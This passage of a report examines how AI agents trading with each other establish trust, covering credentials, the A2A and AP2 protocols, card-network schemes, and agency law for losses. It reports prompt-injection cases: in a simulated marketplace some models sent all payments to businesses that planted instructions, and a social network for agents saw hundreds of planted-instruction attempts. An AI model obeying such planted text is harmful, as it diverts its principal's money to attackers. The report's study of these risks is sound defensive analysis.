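Reid and colleagues identify a second weakness, which is that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise what others have reported. A reputation service therefore has to encourage negative reports. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no working service that both did this and resisted invented accounts.

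Each credential therefore answers a limited question:

| Credential | What it vouches for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | A particular user logged in | Whether the user is honest or can pay |
| Agent ID token | Which agent this is and how its issuer describes it | Whether it will behave as described |
| Delegation token | The user gave this agent these powers | Whether the user has since changed them, and whether the agent will use them well |
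| Signed agent card | The card comes from the holder of a known key, unaltered | Whether the claims on it are true |
| Reputation record | Other accounts reported good dealings | Whether those accounts are independent, and whether the agent has changed since |

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, most of these credentials strengthen the belief that the circumstances are sound. They do little to strengthen the belief that the partner is willing to perform, except by making the partner's principal easier to find afterwards.

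### What the current protocols supply

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August, more than 150 organisations back it, and the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it.

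It is easier for organisations to back a standard than to use it. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used the protocol.

A2A standardises how agents find each other, hand over tasks and return results. It also lets an agent pause a task and request authorisation for the next step. If the agent that receives the request is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request on, and so on until the request reaches a person. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the draft specification does not define what such an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The participants have to settle these points themselves, and the server purchase shows what can happen if they don't.

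The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with consent to a purchase. The buyer signs a "mandate", and a cryptographic fingerprint ties it to the contents of the transaction. If the laboratory approves ten filters for 80 euros and the seller changes the price to 90, the mandate is no longer valid. The protocol also returns a receipt. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) counted more than 60 organisations in payments and finance that supported AP2.

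A valid mandate can still cause harm if someone uses it twice. In *Provable Authority*, Lan and colleagues added a rule to AP2 that each mandate works only once and only in its original context. The rule addresses failures that can occur when many requests arrive at the same time.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent prove its identity to a merchant. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, shows the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. A separate protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout.

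The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative promotes industry standards and open protocols, and supports research on agents' security and identity. It doesn't run a marketplace or decide disputes, so agents can rely on it only through the standards that others adopt.

An institution needs to control admission, set norms, monitor conduct, impose sanctions and provide redress. The current systems cover these functions unevenly:

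| System | Admission | Norms | Monitoring | Sanction | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Signed cards | Message formats | Left to participants | None | None |
| AP2 | None | Terms of each purchase | Receipts | None | Evidence, but no judge |
| Card networks' schemes | Recognition of agents | Network rules | Merchants and banks can see that an agent paid | The networks' existing penalties | The networks' existing dispute procedures |
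| ERC-8004 | Open identity registry | None | Feedback and independent checks | A bad record | None |
| NIST's initiative | Research on identity | Voluntary standards | None | None | None |

The card networks come closest to a complete institution because they already have contracts with banks, which have contracts with merchants. But they designed their dispute procedures for purchases by people. A cardholder can dispute a charge on a stolen card by saying they never made the purchase. A complaint that their agent misunderstood them is different, and the seller may have done everything right.

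The other systems belong almost entirely to the infrastructure layer. They can prove what an agent sent, but they give nobody the authority to suspend it or to order its principal to pay. A marketplace can supply that authority through membership terms that provide for deposits, suspensions and arbitration, while using A2A for messages and AP2 for payments. Agents that meet outside a marketplace have only the messages and mandates to rely on.

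### Evidence from shared environments

Experiments and live platforms both show that much can go wrong among agents with valid accounts. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which 100 customer agents sought services such as restaurant meals and home repairs from 300 business agents. The agents registered with the market and used it to search, negotiate and pay.

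The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse under realistic conditions. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received. As a result, answering fast gave businesses an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

Some businesses in the experiments also tried to manipulate customers. When businesses planted instructions in their messages, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models sent all their payments to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Newer models may do better, but the operator of an open marketplace can't choose which models its members use.

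A signed card or a verified owner would not have prevented either problem, because the businesses were genuine members of the market. The market's software could reduce the bias towards fast answers by collecting offers for ten seconds and then delivering them together in random order, so that a business would gain nothing by answering first. Planted instructions are harder to stop, because the software would have to recognise them in ordinary text.

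Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in posts. One account made 60 of them by posting duplicates. The count does not show how many agents followed the instructions.

A separate disclosure revealed that anyone could edit existing posts on the platform without logging in. An agent that had checked a post and found it harmless could therefore find different text when it returned. Signing posts would expose such changes, but it would not stop an author from planting the instructions in the original post.

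A Moltbook account is also weak evidence of a separate person or an active agent. Security researchers traced the site's more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Ruan cites an earlier count of over 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 were active in the first three weeks.

### Who answers for a loss?

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), the law of agency decides who is responsible. South and colleagues explain that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal can bind a principal who never approved it if the other side reasonably believed that the agent had the power to make it. The doctrine saves traders from investigating every representative they meet. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will apply it to AI agents, since concepts such as intent and consent fit these agents badly.

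Companies can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for wrong information from its chatbot, as if the chatbot were separate from the airline. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its service. By the same reasoning, a filter company should be responsible for its selling agent's statements about the filters.

Suppose a court applied apparent authority to the server purchase. If the agent presented a token with the old limit of $20,000, the seller had good reason to believe the agent could agree to $15,000, and the buyer would probably be bound. If the token showed $10,000, the seller could hardly claim to have been misled. Delegation tokens can therefore protect either side, depending on whether the buyer keeps them current and the seller reads them.

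In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts that programs make. According to South and colleagues, the act encourages the parties to agree on a security procedure. If one party skips the procedure and misses an error that the procedure would have caught, the other party may be able to avoid the error's consequences.

Suppose the two companies had agreed that both agents would recheck their limits before closing. The buyer's agent skipped the check, so this rule would not release the buyer. The buyer would have a better case if the seller's software had skipped a confirmation that would have exposed the error.

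The act also offers relief to an individual who makes a mistake, such as typing 100 filters instead of 10, while dealing with an electronic agent that provides no way to correct the mistake. It appears to offer much less to a company whose own program made the mistake while dealing with another program.

Responsibility for some losses is harder to assign. Suppose a stranger plants an instruction in a public post, a sourcing agent reads it, and the laboratory's agent pays the wrong account on the sourcing agent's advice. The stranger is to blame but may be impossible to find. The sourcing company could have filtered its input better, and the laboratory could have checked the account number. *AI Identity* warns that after several steps of delegation, it may be impossible to trace the harm to a responsible person.

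Reid and colleagues add a case in which no one made a decisive mistake. If thousands of shopping agents all switch to the cheapest supplier at once, they can disrupt a market even though each agent did what its user wanted. An injured supplier would have nobody in particular to sue. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to work out how existing law applies and where new rules are needed.

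Until then, organisations have to settle much of this by contract. The laboratory and the marketplace's other members could agree on the following terms before their agents meet:

- An order binds a principal only up to the limit in the agent's current token.
- A principal bears the loss from an outdated limit until it has reported the change to the marketplace.
- Each principal answers for any agents that its own agent hires.
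- Either side can cancel within a fixed time, for a stated fee.
- A named arbitrator decides disputes on the basis of the marketplace's log.

The third term helps with long chains of delegation, because the seller can claim from the laboratory without tracing every step. The laboratory can then try to recover the money from the sourcing company under the contract between them. The term also gives the laboratory a reason to be careful about which agents its own agent may hire.

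Such terms bind only those who have accepted them. In an open environment, the laboratory may have no contract with the seller beyond the purchase. A court judgment is also of little use against a principal that has no money or that nobody can identify. The laboratory's agent can reduce this risk by paying only through a card network or an escrow service, whose terms apply even when the two sides have agreed on nothing else.
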